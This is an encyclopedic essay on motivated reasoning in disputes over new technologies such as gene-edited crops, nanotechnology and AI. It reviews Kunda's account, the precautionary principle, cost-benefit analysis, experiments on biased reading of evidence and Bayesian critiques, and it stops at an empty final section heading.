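# Motivated reasoning in disputes over the risks of new technology, and the selective use of principles

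## Motivated reasoning, precaution and cost-benefit analysis

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence and arguments. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in connection with health, politics and people's opinions of themselves. It bears on disputes over new technologies, such as nuclear power, genetically modified food and artificial intelligence, because people in these disputes seldom argue from facts alone. They also appeal to general principles, such as "better safe than sorry" or "weigh the costs against the benefits". Such a principle can lead someone to a new conclusion, or give them a respectable defence for one they already held. A person uses a principle selectively when they apply it where it favours their conclusion, but drop or reinterpret it in relevantly similar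 cases where it does not. Both supporters and opponents of a technology can do this.

### Kunda's account

Most current research starts from a distinction that the psychologist Ziva Kunda drew in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) between accuracy goals and directional goals. An accuracy goal is the wish to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, and a directional goal is the wish to reach a particular one. Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes matter more without making any answer more attractive, for instance by telling participants that they will have to justify their judgements to others. These participants rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. People with a directional goal search their memory for beliefs and rules that support the conclusion they want, and sometimes combine these into new beliefs that also support it. A person can have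 both goals at once. Kunda suspected, though nobody had seriously tested it at the time, that the wish to be right might then make the bias worse, because thinking harder about a question gives people more chances to build a case for the answer they prefer.

Kunda also argued that people with directional goals believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and give up the conclusion if they cannot. In doing so, they maintain an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda took from earlier researchers. The justification may consist entirely of true statements and sound rules, but the person does not notice that a different wish would have brought other statements and rules to mind, possibly enough to justify the opposite conclusion.

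An experiment by William Klein and Kunda shows this limit. Participants expected to play a history trivia game with a man who would be either their partner or their opponent, and they first saw him answer every sample question correctly. His future opponents rated his ability lower than his future partners did, but still above average, since they had just seen his perfect score. They justified the lower rating by judging the average student to be better at the game, and luck to matter more, than the partners did.

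Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) reviewed the research in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* and concluded that the basic effect is robust, because studies have repeatedly found it across different topics, designs and measures. The mechanism is much less settled. Kunda explained the effect mainly by biased memory, but a meta-analysis found only a small tendency to remember congenial information better, and the results varied considerably between studies. The evidence is clearest for bias in how people evaluate information once they have it. These findings weaken Kunda's account of memory more than the point about justification, which Hutmacher and colleagues still count among the main limits on motivated reasoning.

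### Lying, advocacy and bias without a motive

Unlike liars, motivated reasoners do not know that the evidence supports a different conclusion, and they would sincerely object to being accused of lying. Careful thought offers little protection. In *What is Motivated Reasoning*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan points to research in which people's goals unconsciously steered their slow, systematic analysis as well as their gut reactions, and to studies that found the same thing in expert scientists.

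In a lawyer's brief, the client's interest determines the conclusion in advance. The judge knows this, the other side files its own brief, and the lawyer need not believe the argument. An industry association or campaign group that argues openly for its side is doing much the same, and its arguments may be good. Motivated reasoning begins when advocates start to mistake their own case for an impartial assessment.

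The hardest thing to distinguish from motivated reasoning is confirmation bias, which also occurs in people who have no stake in the answer. When people test a hypothesis, they tend to look for cases that fit it. In a 1979 experiment by Mark Snyder and Nancy Cantor, participants read a long description of a person and some days later judged whether that person would suit a job, described to some as a job for an extravert and to others as a job for an introvert. Each group recalled more facts that fitted the job in question and judged the person better suited to it, though nobody had any reason to prefer one answer. Kunda suggested that a motive might affect only which question people ask. Someone who dislikes a technology asks "Is it dangerous?", someone who likes it asks "Is it safe?", and each then looks for evidence that fits, as people ordinarily do when testing a hypothesis. Strong prior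 beliefs make the distinction harder still, because a person who updates on them properly will also be more critical of surprising evidence.

### Why a principle makes a good justification

People who need a case that would satisfy a dispassionate observer can cite a general principle, since "I don't like it" or "my firm makes it" would not be enough. Other people already accept the principle, it doesn't mention anyone's interests, and it seems to settle the matter from outside the dispute. Several respected principles are also available at any time, so a person who dislikes the result of applying one can try another.

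Kunda had some evidence that directional goals affect the choice of rules as well as the choice of facts. It comes from a well-known puzzle in which a witness reports that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. Participants learn how reliable the witness is and how common green cabs are, and then estimate the probability that the cab was green. Most people mistakenly ignore how common green cabs are. Ginossar and Trope (1987) asked some participants to answer as though they were the lawyer for the green cab company. These participants did use that information, and gave much lower estimates when green cabs were rare. They evidently knew the right statistical rule and used it when it helped the client.

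The study is only suggestive. Its participants were playing an advocate, so it does not show that they fooled themselves. Kunda also pointed out that they may just have thought harder, because the design could not show whether they would have dropped the rule if it had hurt the client.

Vague words also make motivated reasoning easier. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (1989) found that people rate themselves above average mostly on traits that can mean many things, such as sensitivity, because each person can define the trait by whatever they are good at. The effect shrank when the experimenters asked people to use a specific definition. A policy principle that depends on words like "serious" or "plausible" seems to offer the same freedom. But these experiments were about statistics and self-image, so the idea that people treat principles of technology policy the same way is a reasonable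 guess that needs its own evidence.

### Two principles for deciding about technology

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action against a serious possible harm before scientists have established it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of its appeal to cases like asbestos. People in charge disregarded the danger because they lacked proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time the proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

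Versions of the precautionary principle differ a great deal in strength. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is a weak one. When there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", it bars states from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This removes one excuse for doing nothing, but a government can still decline to act because the measure costs too much or the threat is too small.

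The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains a strong version of the principle. In this statement, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others who met at the Wingspread centre in the United States held that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They also placed the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity instead of the public. Unlike the Rio wording, theirs does not require the threat to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. In practice, the Rio wording allows a regulator to act on doubts about a product, whereas the Wingspread wording requires the maker to answer them. Both versions leave open how plausible a threat must be and what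 counts as a precaution.

Cost-benefit analysis means choosing among policies by adding up their expected benefits and costs, usually in money and discounted over time. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) sets out the standard test for programmes of the US federal government, which is net present value:

$$NPV = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \frac{E[B_t] - E[C_t]}{(1+r)^t}$$

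Here $E[B_t]$ and $E[C_t]$ are the expected benefits and costs in year $t$, $T$ is the last year in the analysis, and $r$ is the discount rate, which makes later gains and losses count for less. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $500 million enters the sum as a cost of $5 million. A programme is generally worth having if the total is positive and worth avoiding if it is negative. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked a 2023 replacement and restored the 1992 text as current guidance.

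British practice is similar. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, recommends cost-benefit analysis for comparing a shortlist of options in detail, but it classes some effects, such as those on national security, as generally impossible to express in money. Officials are expected to quantify these effects in other units where they can and describe them in words where they can't. Someone then has to judge how much importance to give the effects described in words relative to the monetary total.

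Supporters of precaution and supporters of cost-benefit analysis have long disagreed. The Wingspread participants complained that cost-benefit analysis gives new products the benefit of the doubt, while critics of precaution call it paralysing and unscientific. The dispute reflects an older division in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a consequentialist principle as one that makes the rightness of an act depend only on its consequences. A deontological principle makes rightness depend at least partly on the act itself, for example on whether it breaks a promise or violates someone's rights. Cost-benefit analysis is closer to consequentialism, but a precautionary rule can be based on either kind of principle.

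### Why new technologies leave motives more room

According to Hutmacher and colleagues, motivated reasoning seems to be particularly common when information is ambiguous. They also say it is limited when events can prove a belief wrong. For example, there is no point in believing oneself a gifted athlete if the next race will show otherwise.

There is little evidence about the risks of a new technology because few people have used it for long. Decision theorists speak of risk when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, of uncertainty when the probabilities are missing or imprecise, and of ignorance when even the list of outcomes is incomplete. A technology in its first years often falls under uncertainty or ignorance, so any probability used in an argument about it is partly a matter of choice. People also disagree about what would count as a harm. If a gene from a crop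 turns up in a wild plant, one person may consider that damage in itself, while another wants to know whether the plant or anything that feeds on it is worse off.

Finally, feedback is slow. The harms of asbestos took so long to appear that an optimist about it could have spent a whole career without meeting decisive evidence to the contrary. A prohibition protects pessimists from refutation too, because it stops the feedback altogether. For example, a forecast that a crop will cause disaster cannot be proved wrong if no one ever plants it.

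Having less evidence does not always make motivated reasoning easier, though. Kunda discusses a study in which men expecting a date with a woman knew little about her beyond her tastes in food, colours and the like. They rated her no more likeable than did men expecting only a brief meeting, although in earlier studies with richer descriptions people had warmed to their prospective dates. Kunda concluded that people need some information to support what they want to believe. If so, motivated reasoning would be easiest on subjects where there is plenty to say but little that settles the question. Most public disputes about technology look like this, with many early studies, analogies and expert opinions but few long-run measurements.

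### A gene-edited crop

Suppose a company edits wheat genes to make the plant resist a fungal disease, and asks permission to sell the seed. Precaution would probably come up early. According to the Biosafety Clearing-House's training material, the objective of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on living modified organisms, refers to the precautionary approach in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration.

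An ecologist on the review panel has no view about this wheat yet, but she believes that if a new plant could pass a trait to wild relatives, and nobody could then remove the trait, growers should wait for field trials, however the breeder produced the plant. She finds that the wheat might sometimes cross with the grasses near the planned fields, so she votes for two years of trials. She would ask the same of a conventionally bred wheat with the same resistance.

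A campaigner opposes the wheat from the day he hears of it because he dislikes the power of large seed companies. He looks into its costs and benefits, but loses interest when he learns that farmers would spray far less fungicide. Then he thinks of "better safe than sorry". It fits his opposition so well that he soon feels it was his concern from the start, and he too calls for two years of trials.

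An agronomist at the company wants the wheat on the market. She adds up the fungicide saved and the extra grain, but enters zero for crossing with wild grasses because nobody has measured any. Last year she opposed a competitor's crop because nobody had measured its effects on wild plants, but she does not connect the two decisions.

At the hearing, the ecologist and the campaigner could submit the same argument, and it would be equally sound from either. Neither the campaigner's motive nor the agronomist's affects whether the wheat is safe. Two years later the trials find no crossing, and the ecologist votes to approve the wheat. The campaigner decides that two years was too short. When a colleague mentions older varieties that breeders made by irradiating seed, without such trials, he answers that those are a different matter.

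## How prior attitudes change the reading of evidence about a technology

The campaigner and the agronomist in the wheat example both had a prior attitude, a feeling for or against the technology before they saw the evidence. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell how such a feeling affects a person's reading of evidence, because people who like a technology tend to come across different articles from people who dislike it. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving everyone the same information and comparing how they interpret it.

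### Nanotechnology in 2006

In 2006 few Americans had heard much about nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices on the scale of atoms and molecules. Polls found that those who had were mostly in favour of it, and some researchers expected everyone else to support it too as they learned more. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested this expectation in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* on 1,862 adults from a national online panel.

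All participants read a short neutral definition. About 1,500 read nothing else. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and better treatments for disease, and a paragraph on possible risks, such as harm to people who breathe in the particles and invisible monitoring devices that could threaten privacy. All participants then chose one of four answers, from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

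The two paragraphs made no difference to the average score, but the researchers had predicted that people with different values would move in opposite directions. They measured these values on two scales. The first runs from hierarchical to egalitarian, by how far people think things like sex, race and class should determine who gets what. The second runs from individualist to communitarian, by whether they think individuals should look after themselves without interference or society should secure everyone's basic needs. Kahan and others use the term cultural cognition for the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit such values. On this theory, individualists are slow to accept that an industry's products are dangerous, since that would justify restricting commerce, which they admire, while egalitarians who blame industry for inequality readily believe that it also damages people's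 health.

| Group | Definition only | With balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchical people | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The differences are in the predicted directions, but they are small. On a scale three points long, hierarchical individualists were 0.08 points less favourable than egalitarian communitarians without the information and 0.24 points more favourable with it. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so find it more easily. Even then, the divergence between hierarchical people and egalitarians was significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*,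 an earlier paper on the same data, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues reported no significant divergence between Republicans and Democrats. When the study appeared in a journal as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), the researchers called their evidence strong, which seems generous for differences of this size. The evidence also covers only Americans, and in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan suspects that the two worldview scales would work poorly in other countries if researchers simply translated them.

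The experiment is more convincing as evidence against the idea that learning about a technology makes people approve of it. Among people who read only the definition, 81 per cent of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. But those familiar with it were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage, and learning about nanotechnology is very unlikely to have caused that. Some people probably have an outlook that makes them both relaxed about many risks and curious about new technology. People who had known little about nanotechnology were also no more favourable on average after reading the two paragraphs.

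In the group that read only the definition of nanotechnology, 81 per cent had previously heard little or nothing about it, so most participants cannot have had a settled attitude to it. Yet 89 per cent of the group gave an opinion on its risks and benefits. Whether nanotechnology made them feel good or bad predicted this opinion better than their education, politics or prior knowledge did. People who worried about nuclear power and global warming felt more negative about nanotechnology, so they may have been applying their feelings about older technologies to a new one.

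Kahan and colleagues saw the same kind of reaction in officials in Berkeley, California, which in December 2006 became the first place in the United States to regulate nanotechnology. The city required firms to report how they would handle nanoparticles safely. Its hazardous waste director had never heard of nanotechnology before the local university proposed a laboratory, and he began by asking the university what a nanoparticle was. The city's advisers found that scientists were only beginning to understand the health effects, and concluded that precaution was in order. Kahan and colleagues thought this quick decision looked like reasoning from feeling. But asking firms for a report is also a sensible response to ignorance, and the decision alone can't show which it was.

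The experiment has a similar problem, because the participants may not have misread anything. Whether risks outweigh benefits depends partly on how much a person cares about each. Someone who values privacy highly and has no use for stain-resistant clothing could understand both paragraphs perfectly and still oppose nanotechnology.

### A test with a right answer

To catch people misreading evidence, experimenters need evidence that has a correct reading. Many of them use a contingency table, a small grid that counts the good and bad outcomes of two alternatives. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, gave tables of this kind to German adults. They were interested in the common hope that governments can overcome doubts about AI by publishing the results of pilot projects. One of their tables gave the supposed results of a survey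 of people who had applied for a resident's parking permit. Participants saw the counts but not the percentages:

| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78.0% |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 | 83.1% |

Participants had to say whether the clerks or the AI system received the better rating. The AI system did, with 202 of its 243 applicants satisfied (83.1 per cent), compared with 348 of 446 (78.0 per cent) for the clerks. At a glance the clerks seem to have done better because they had far more satisfied applicants, but they also had more applicants altogether.

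Each participant saw one of four versions of the table. Two versions compared clerks with AI, and the researchers swapped the numbers between them so that AI did better in one and the clerks in the other. The other two served as controls, with the same numbers but rows labeled Municipality A and Municipality B. Attitudes to AI made no difference to accuracy on the control versions, which suggests that AI enthusiasts were not, for example, simply better at arithmetic.

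The parking study had 1,692 participants. A second study, with 2,464 participants, used two tables. One compared safety incidents in test drives of self-driving and conventional cars, and the other compared how well AI and psychiatric experts predicted which prisoners would reoffend after early release. Before seeing any table, participants answered many questions about their attitude to AI and a few about how far the government should regulate it.

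In the parking study, people whose attitude strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than people who saw neutral labels, and people whose attitude strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. The results for cars were similar. For prisoners, an unwelcome answer again made people much less accurate, but a welcome one did not make them more accurate. These figures are estimates for people at the far ends of the attitude scale, and the effect is smaller nearer the middle. They also combine enthusiasts who saw a table in which AI did worse with sceptics who saw one in which it did better, so they do not show which side was more biased.

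Participants found the tables hard. Guessing between the two possible answers would give the right one half the time, and participants were right on average 52 per cent of the time in the parking study, 66 per cent in the study on cars and 61 per cent in the one on prisoners. Many probably never worked out the percentages and chose an answer based on their opinion of AI. That is a biased reading of the evidence, but it is different from seeing that the figures favour AI and refusing to accept it.

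Views on regulation had a weaker and less consistent effect. They made no significant difference in the parking study. For cars, people were slightly more accurate when the answer suited their views, but the group with neutral labels showed a slight trend in the opposite direction, so the result is hard to interpret. The effect was clearest for prisoners, where an answer that went against people's views lowered their accuracy by up to 15 points.

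This could mean that a general feeling about AI distorts people's reading of evidence more than a policy opinion does. Hemesath and Tepe had expected something like this, since German voters had not yet divided into firm camps over AI regulation. But they also measured the policy opinion with a single question, which is less precise and would by itself make the opinion's effect look weaker. That question asked whether the government should regulate AI more strictly, and they dropped the other regulation questions because the answers were too inconsistent with one another. The attitude scale had many questions, and the answers to them were very consistent.

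### Whether skill with numbers makes the bias worse

An American experiment by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) suggested that people who are good at arithmetic can be more biased in how they read evidence. Participants took a numeracy test and then read a contingency table about either a skin cream or gun control. Numerate people did better than others on the skin cream, but on gun control they did better only when the correct answer suited their politics. The most numerate people on each side therefore disagreed most about what the figures showed, which would be surprising if people were biased because they skipped the arithmetic.

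Researchers call this effect motivated numeracy. The proposed explanation is identity-protective cognition, which is motivated reasoning aimed at keeping one's beliefs in line with those of one's group. In a table like the one about parking permits, the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. Numerate people who like that answer have no reason to look further, while those who dislike it check the figures, do the division and find the correct answer, which they prefer. People who can't do the division tend to get it wrong whichever answer they prefer. The explanation fits Kunda's suspicion that harder thinking might make bias worse.

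Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted six independent studies that failed to reproduce it and one that succeeded, in an Australian sample. They described three more studies as mixed, including a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021), who recorded their predictions and methods before collecting data. The original researchers replied that the failures might be due to small samples of easily recruited people who did not represent ordinary Americans.

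Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own preregistered study to meet that objection. Their 2,355 participants, twice as many as in the original study, came from a nationally representative panel, which one of the original researchers had agreed was representative enough. Participants answered nine numeracy questions and then read a table comparing cities that had adopted a policy with cities that had not. The policy concerned gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation, and the numbers in the table were the same as in the original experiment.

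People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to give the correct answer when it suited their politics. Numerate people were more accurate than others, but their advantage was practically the same whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original study's topic, the political gap was about 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points in the more numerate half. This reversed the original pattern, but the difference between the halves was not statistically significant. Only taxation produced a pattern like the original one, and that was not significant either.

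Part of the 9.3-point gap might come from participants' prior beliefs about how likely it was that the policy worked. When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for these beliefs, a political gap of about 8 points remained, though that alone does not prove that a motive caused it.

This study and the earlier failures make it hard to maintain that numerate people are generally more biased. They make fewer mistakes, even when the correct answer is unwelcome. But numeracy did not shrink the political gap across the five topics combined, so it seems to improve people's accuracy without making them more even-handed. It is less certain that this also holds for technology, because none of the five topics was a technology, and Hemesath and Tepe controlled for education, age and sex instead of measuring numeracy.

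### The same evidence from a different source

People usually learn about a technology from someone, and they may have an attitude to that person as well as to the technology. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a second nanotechnology experiment, which tested whether the source of an argument affects how people respond to it. Participants who read unattributed arguments about nanotechnology's risks and benefits divided along the usual cultural lines. Others read the same arguments from fictional policy experts, and tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever position that expert took. When participants saw experts with values like their own on both sides, people with different outlooks disagreed less.

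In a third experiment, everyone read the same balanced information, but the researchers varied which use of nanotechnology they emphasised. When they emphasised consumer goods, individualists saw greater benefits, and egalitarians and communitarians saw greater risks. When they emphasised pollution monitoring, the pattern reversed. People with the same values could therefore judge nanotechnology differently, depending on whether they approved of the use they had in mind. Even reading about a reassuring use, removing arsenic from groundwater, made people more worried about nanotechnology overall, apparently because their alarm about arsenic spread to the technology.

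These experiments used invented experts. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, used a real case in which an agency had made the same argument under presidents of both parties. Citrus greening is an incurable bacterial disease that has devastated orange growing in Florida. In January 2021, days before Donald Trump's first presidency ended, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved spraying citrus trees with streptomycin, an antibiotic that doctors also use. Opponents challenged the approval in court, and under Joe Biden the agency defended it with the same scientific report. The researchers could therefore truthfully attribute the same safety evidence to the agency under either president.

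The researchers recruited 5,566 Democrats and told all of them about the disease and the spraying. Four-fifths then read the case against spraying, including that the European Union and Brazil do not allow it and that antibiotics in farming may contribute to resistant bacteria. These participants also read the agency's defence. Half read that the agency had made it under Biden, and half under Trump. The text was identical apart from the president's name and a photograph.

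Of those who read Biden's name, 28.6 per cent wanted the spraying to remain legal, compared with 21.1 per cent of those who read Trump's. Those who read Trump's name also trusted the agency's evaluation less. Each participant could give part of a one-dollar bonus to a non-partisan organisation that opposes the spraying, and the average gift was 39 cents among those who read Trump's name and 34 cents among those who read Biden's. The difference in support was about the same when the text mentioned only "the relevant regulatory agency", so a particular dislike of the EPA does not explain it.

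Some days later, however, the name of the president made no significant difference, on average, to how much participants would pay for an orange juice gift card. The researchers measured this among those who drank orange juice, in a survey that seemed to be about grocery shops.

The remaining fifth of the sample read neither the objections nor the agency's defence, and 46.9 per cent of them wanted the spraying to remain legal. Support was about 18 points lower among people who had read both sides' arguments with Biden's name attached. Replacing Biden with Trump lowered it by a further 7.5 points. The participants were clearly responding to the arguments as well as to the president, but they gave the agency's side less credit when it came from the other party's administration.

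Unlike the contingency tables, this experiment had no correct answer, so it cannot show that either group judged the spraying wrongly. A Democrat who thought that Trump's officials had pressured the agency's scientists would have had some reason to trust the same sentences less. The sample also included no Republicans, because the recruitment website did not have enough of them for a study of this size, so the experiment does not show whether Republicans would have reacted to Biden's name in the same way.

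## Whether biased readings show motivation or ordinary updating

A sceptic may misread a table in which AI does well because they dislike the result, or because they find it hard to believe. The two usually go together, since people who dislike a technology also tend to expect bad results from it. Critics of the research on motivated reasoning therefore argue that many of its findings can be explained without motivation. People who have different prior beliefs, or who trust a source to different degrees, should read the same evidence differently even if they want only the truth.

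### Two readers of the same study

Bayesian updating means revising the probability of a claim by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Let $S$ be the claim that a technology is safe, and $E$ the fact that a study has called it safe. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability:

$$P(S \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(E \mid S)\,P(S) + P(E \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}$$

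Here $P(S)$ is the prior belief. The ratio of $P(E \mid S)$ to $P(E \mid \text{not } S)$, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the study supports the claim. A ratio of 1 means a "safe" result was equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so the result should change nobody's mind.

Suppose Reader A thinks the technology is probably safe and trusts the researchers. Reader B thinks it is probably dangerous and suspects the researchers would have called it safe in almost any case.

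| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior belief that the technology is safe | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance of the study saying "safe" if it is safe | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of the study saying "safe" if it is not | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Likelihood ratio of "safe" | 4.5 | 1.125 |
| Belief after the study says "safe" | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Belief if it had said "dangerous" | 0.33 | 0.11 |

For A, the rule gives 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.04), which is 0.95, and for B, 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.64), which is 0.22. Both follow the rule and neither has a motive, but the gap between them grows from 0.60 to 0.73 because they trust the study to different degrees. If B had trusted it as much as A did, B would have ended at 0.53 and the gap would have narrowed.

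The same study can even move readers' beliefs in opposite directions. If B believed that firms publish reassuring studies mostly when they have something to hide, B might put the two chances at 0.8 and 0.9, and the study would lower B's belief to 0.18.

Prior beliefs also affect how good a study looks. Suppose that half of all safety studies are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other half report "safe" or "dangerous" at random. After reading a study that reports "safe", someone who was already 80 per cent sure of safety should raise the probability that the study is sound from 50 to 62 per cent. Someone who was 20 per cent sure should lower it to 29 per cent. In many experiments, participants rate how convincing or well conducted a study is, and researchers treat such differences as a sign of bias.

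### The case against the experiments

Druckman and McGrath (2018) applied this argument to research on climate change in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*. In one experiment they discuss, people read that scientists agree humans are changing the climate. The message persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have been protecting their existing belief, or they may already have had little confidence in climate scientists.

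In another experiment, Republicans read one of eight messages from a former congressman calling for government action on the climate. None of the messages increased their support for action, and three reduced it. Even the drop in support could be an honest inference, like B's in the case of the suspicious firm. Republicans who think a speaker is addressing people with interests opposite to their own have some reason to oppose what the speaker recommends.

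Druckman and McGrath argued that the climate studies offered little clear evidence for or against motivated reasoning; they did not claim that it is rare. Distinguishing it from distrust of a source matters in practice because people who distrust a source may accept the same finding from one they trust, whereas people protecting a conclusion will probably find fault with the next source too.

In the example of sound and worthless studies, readers who want only the truth judge unwelcome evidence to be weaker. Druckman and McGrath made the problem look easier than it is by treating such judgments as a mark of directional reasoning. They held that people who want the truth judge the strength of evidence without regard to their prior belief on the question.

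Random assignment normally rules out rival explanations because the groups differ only in what the experimenter changed. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argued in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* that it doesn't do so in the usual designs, because the experimenter changes other things along with the motive. When researchers swap the rows of a table so that AI outperforms the clerks, they make the answer both less welcome and more surprising to sceptics. Replacing Biden's name with Trump's on a safety assessment also changes how much reason a Democrat has to trust it.

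Kahan replies that the wish to share the beliefs of one's group causes both the prior belief and the weight a person gives to new evidence, so the prior only appears to explain the biased reading (discussed in Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, 2024, *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*). That may be true, but the experiments cannot establish it, because the prior belief could equally have come from honest reasoning.

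Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also question whether Kahan's explanation of the numeracy effect involves motivated reasoning. Numerate people who check an unwelcome answer have a motive to reason, but the reasoning itself is sound. The dispute is partly about how to define motivated reasoning. Kunda's definition includes cases where a wish affects how people look for evidence, so checking only the unwelcome answers would count.

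The political scientist Andrew Little examined the problem formally in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating* (2025). Little and Nunnari explain in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (2025) that a motive is nearly impossible to detect if it changes only a person's prior belief. Suppose a toxicologist and a campaigner both put the chance that a pesticide is safe at 0.2, the toxicologist because of earlier studies and the campaigner because he dislikes the manufacturer. If they trust new studies equally, they will respond to each one in the same way. A motive becomes detectable when it affects whether people accept or remember new information.

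Little and Nunnari consider the undetectable kind less harmful in the long run, because people who differ only in their priors will come to agree if they see enough evidence. For a new technology, though, that evidence may take decades to arrive.

### Experiments that deal with prior beliefs

Defenders of the research have replied in part by choosing their evidence more carefully. Ditto and colleagues (2019) told critics of their meta-analysis that they had selected the studies least open to a Bayesian explanation. They added that most scientists and laypeople regard these studies as demonstrations of bias. This argument is weaker, because the critics are claiming that the usual interpretation is mistaken.

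A more direct method is to measure beliefs and wishes separately. In a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, which Hutmacher and colleagues describe, participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, some of them without knowing its results. Both beliefs and wishes biased their judgements. Stagnaro and colleagues found that most of the political gap in their tables remained after they accounted for prior beliefs.

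Such results are evidence of a motive, but measuring a belief does not show where it came from. When people want a policy and believe it works, either attitude may have caused the other. The measurements may also be wrong. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) warns that the usual methods may not reveal the real beliefs of people with a stake in the answer, and that this error can look like self-serving belief. For example, a shareholder whom researchers pay for correct forecasts might bet that the firm's product is dangerous, to insure against losses on the shares. The paper also offers a way to separate this error from a real distortion of belief.

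Thaler (2020) avoided much of this difficulty in *The Fake News Effect* by giving people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source's truthfulness. Participants first answered a factual question with their median guess, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess, and judged whether the source was telling the truth. By a participant's own estimate, a truthful source was equally likely to send either message, and so was an untruthful one. Someone who wanted only the truth would therefore trust both messages equally.

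Thaler's model makes this precise by writing Bayes' rule in logarithms and adding a term for motive. In simplified form, with $T$ for a truthful source, $F$ for an untruthful one and $x$ for the message:

$$\log\frac{P(T \mid x)}{P(F \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(T)}{P(F)} + \log\frac{P(x \mid T)}{P(x \mid F)} + \varphi\,m(x)$$

The first term on the right is the person's initial trust in the source. The second is zero because of how Thaler chose the messages. In the third, $m(x)$ is positive for a welcome message and negative for an unwelcome one, and $\varphi$ measures how strongly motives affect the judgement. For a Bayesian, $\varphi$ is zero. The test also rules out several errors that need no motive, such as giving too much weight to prior beliefs or too little to new information. These errors alter only the first two terms, which are the same for both messages.

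Thaler found politically motivated reasoning about immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. People tended to trust the messages that moved them towards beliefs they found attractive. This is much stronger evidence of a motive than a difference in how people rate a study, but outside an experiment people seldom learn about a technology by being told that their guess is too low.

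Thaler also used the test in reverse, to find out which questions evoke a motive. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) concludes that people do not necessarily engage in motivated reasoning just because an answer would be good news. A technology's safety is good news for almost everyone, but this alone apparently does not make people overrate the evidence that it is safe. They presumably need another stake in the answer, such as a political commitment.

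In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) told some people a fact that seemed relevant to a moral or political view and asked what they now thought. They asked others what they would think if the same fact were true. According to Little and Nunnari, people changed their views less in response to the real fact than to the hypothetical, particularly when it was unfavourable to their side. Lilley and Wheaton attribute this to people having less reason to resist a hypothetical. But people can doubt a fact they are told, whereas people given the hypothetical were asked to assume it was true, so the comparison shows a motive only if doubt cannot account for the difference.

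### Experiments that change the motive

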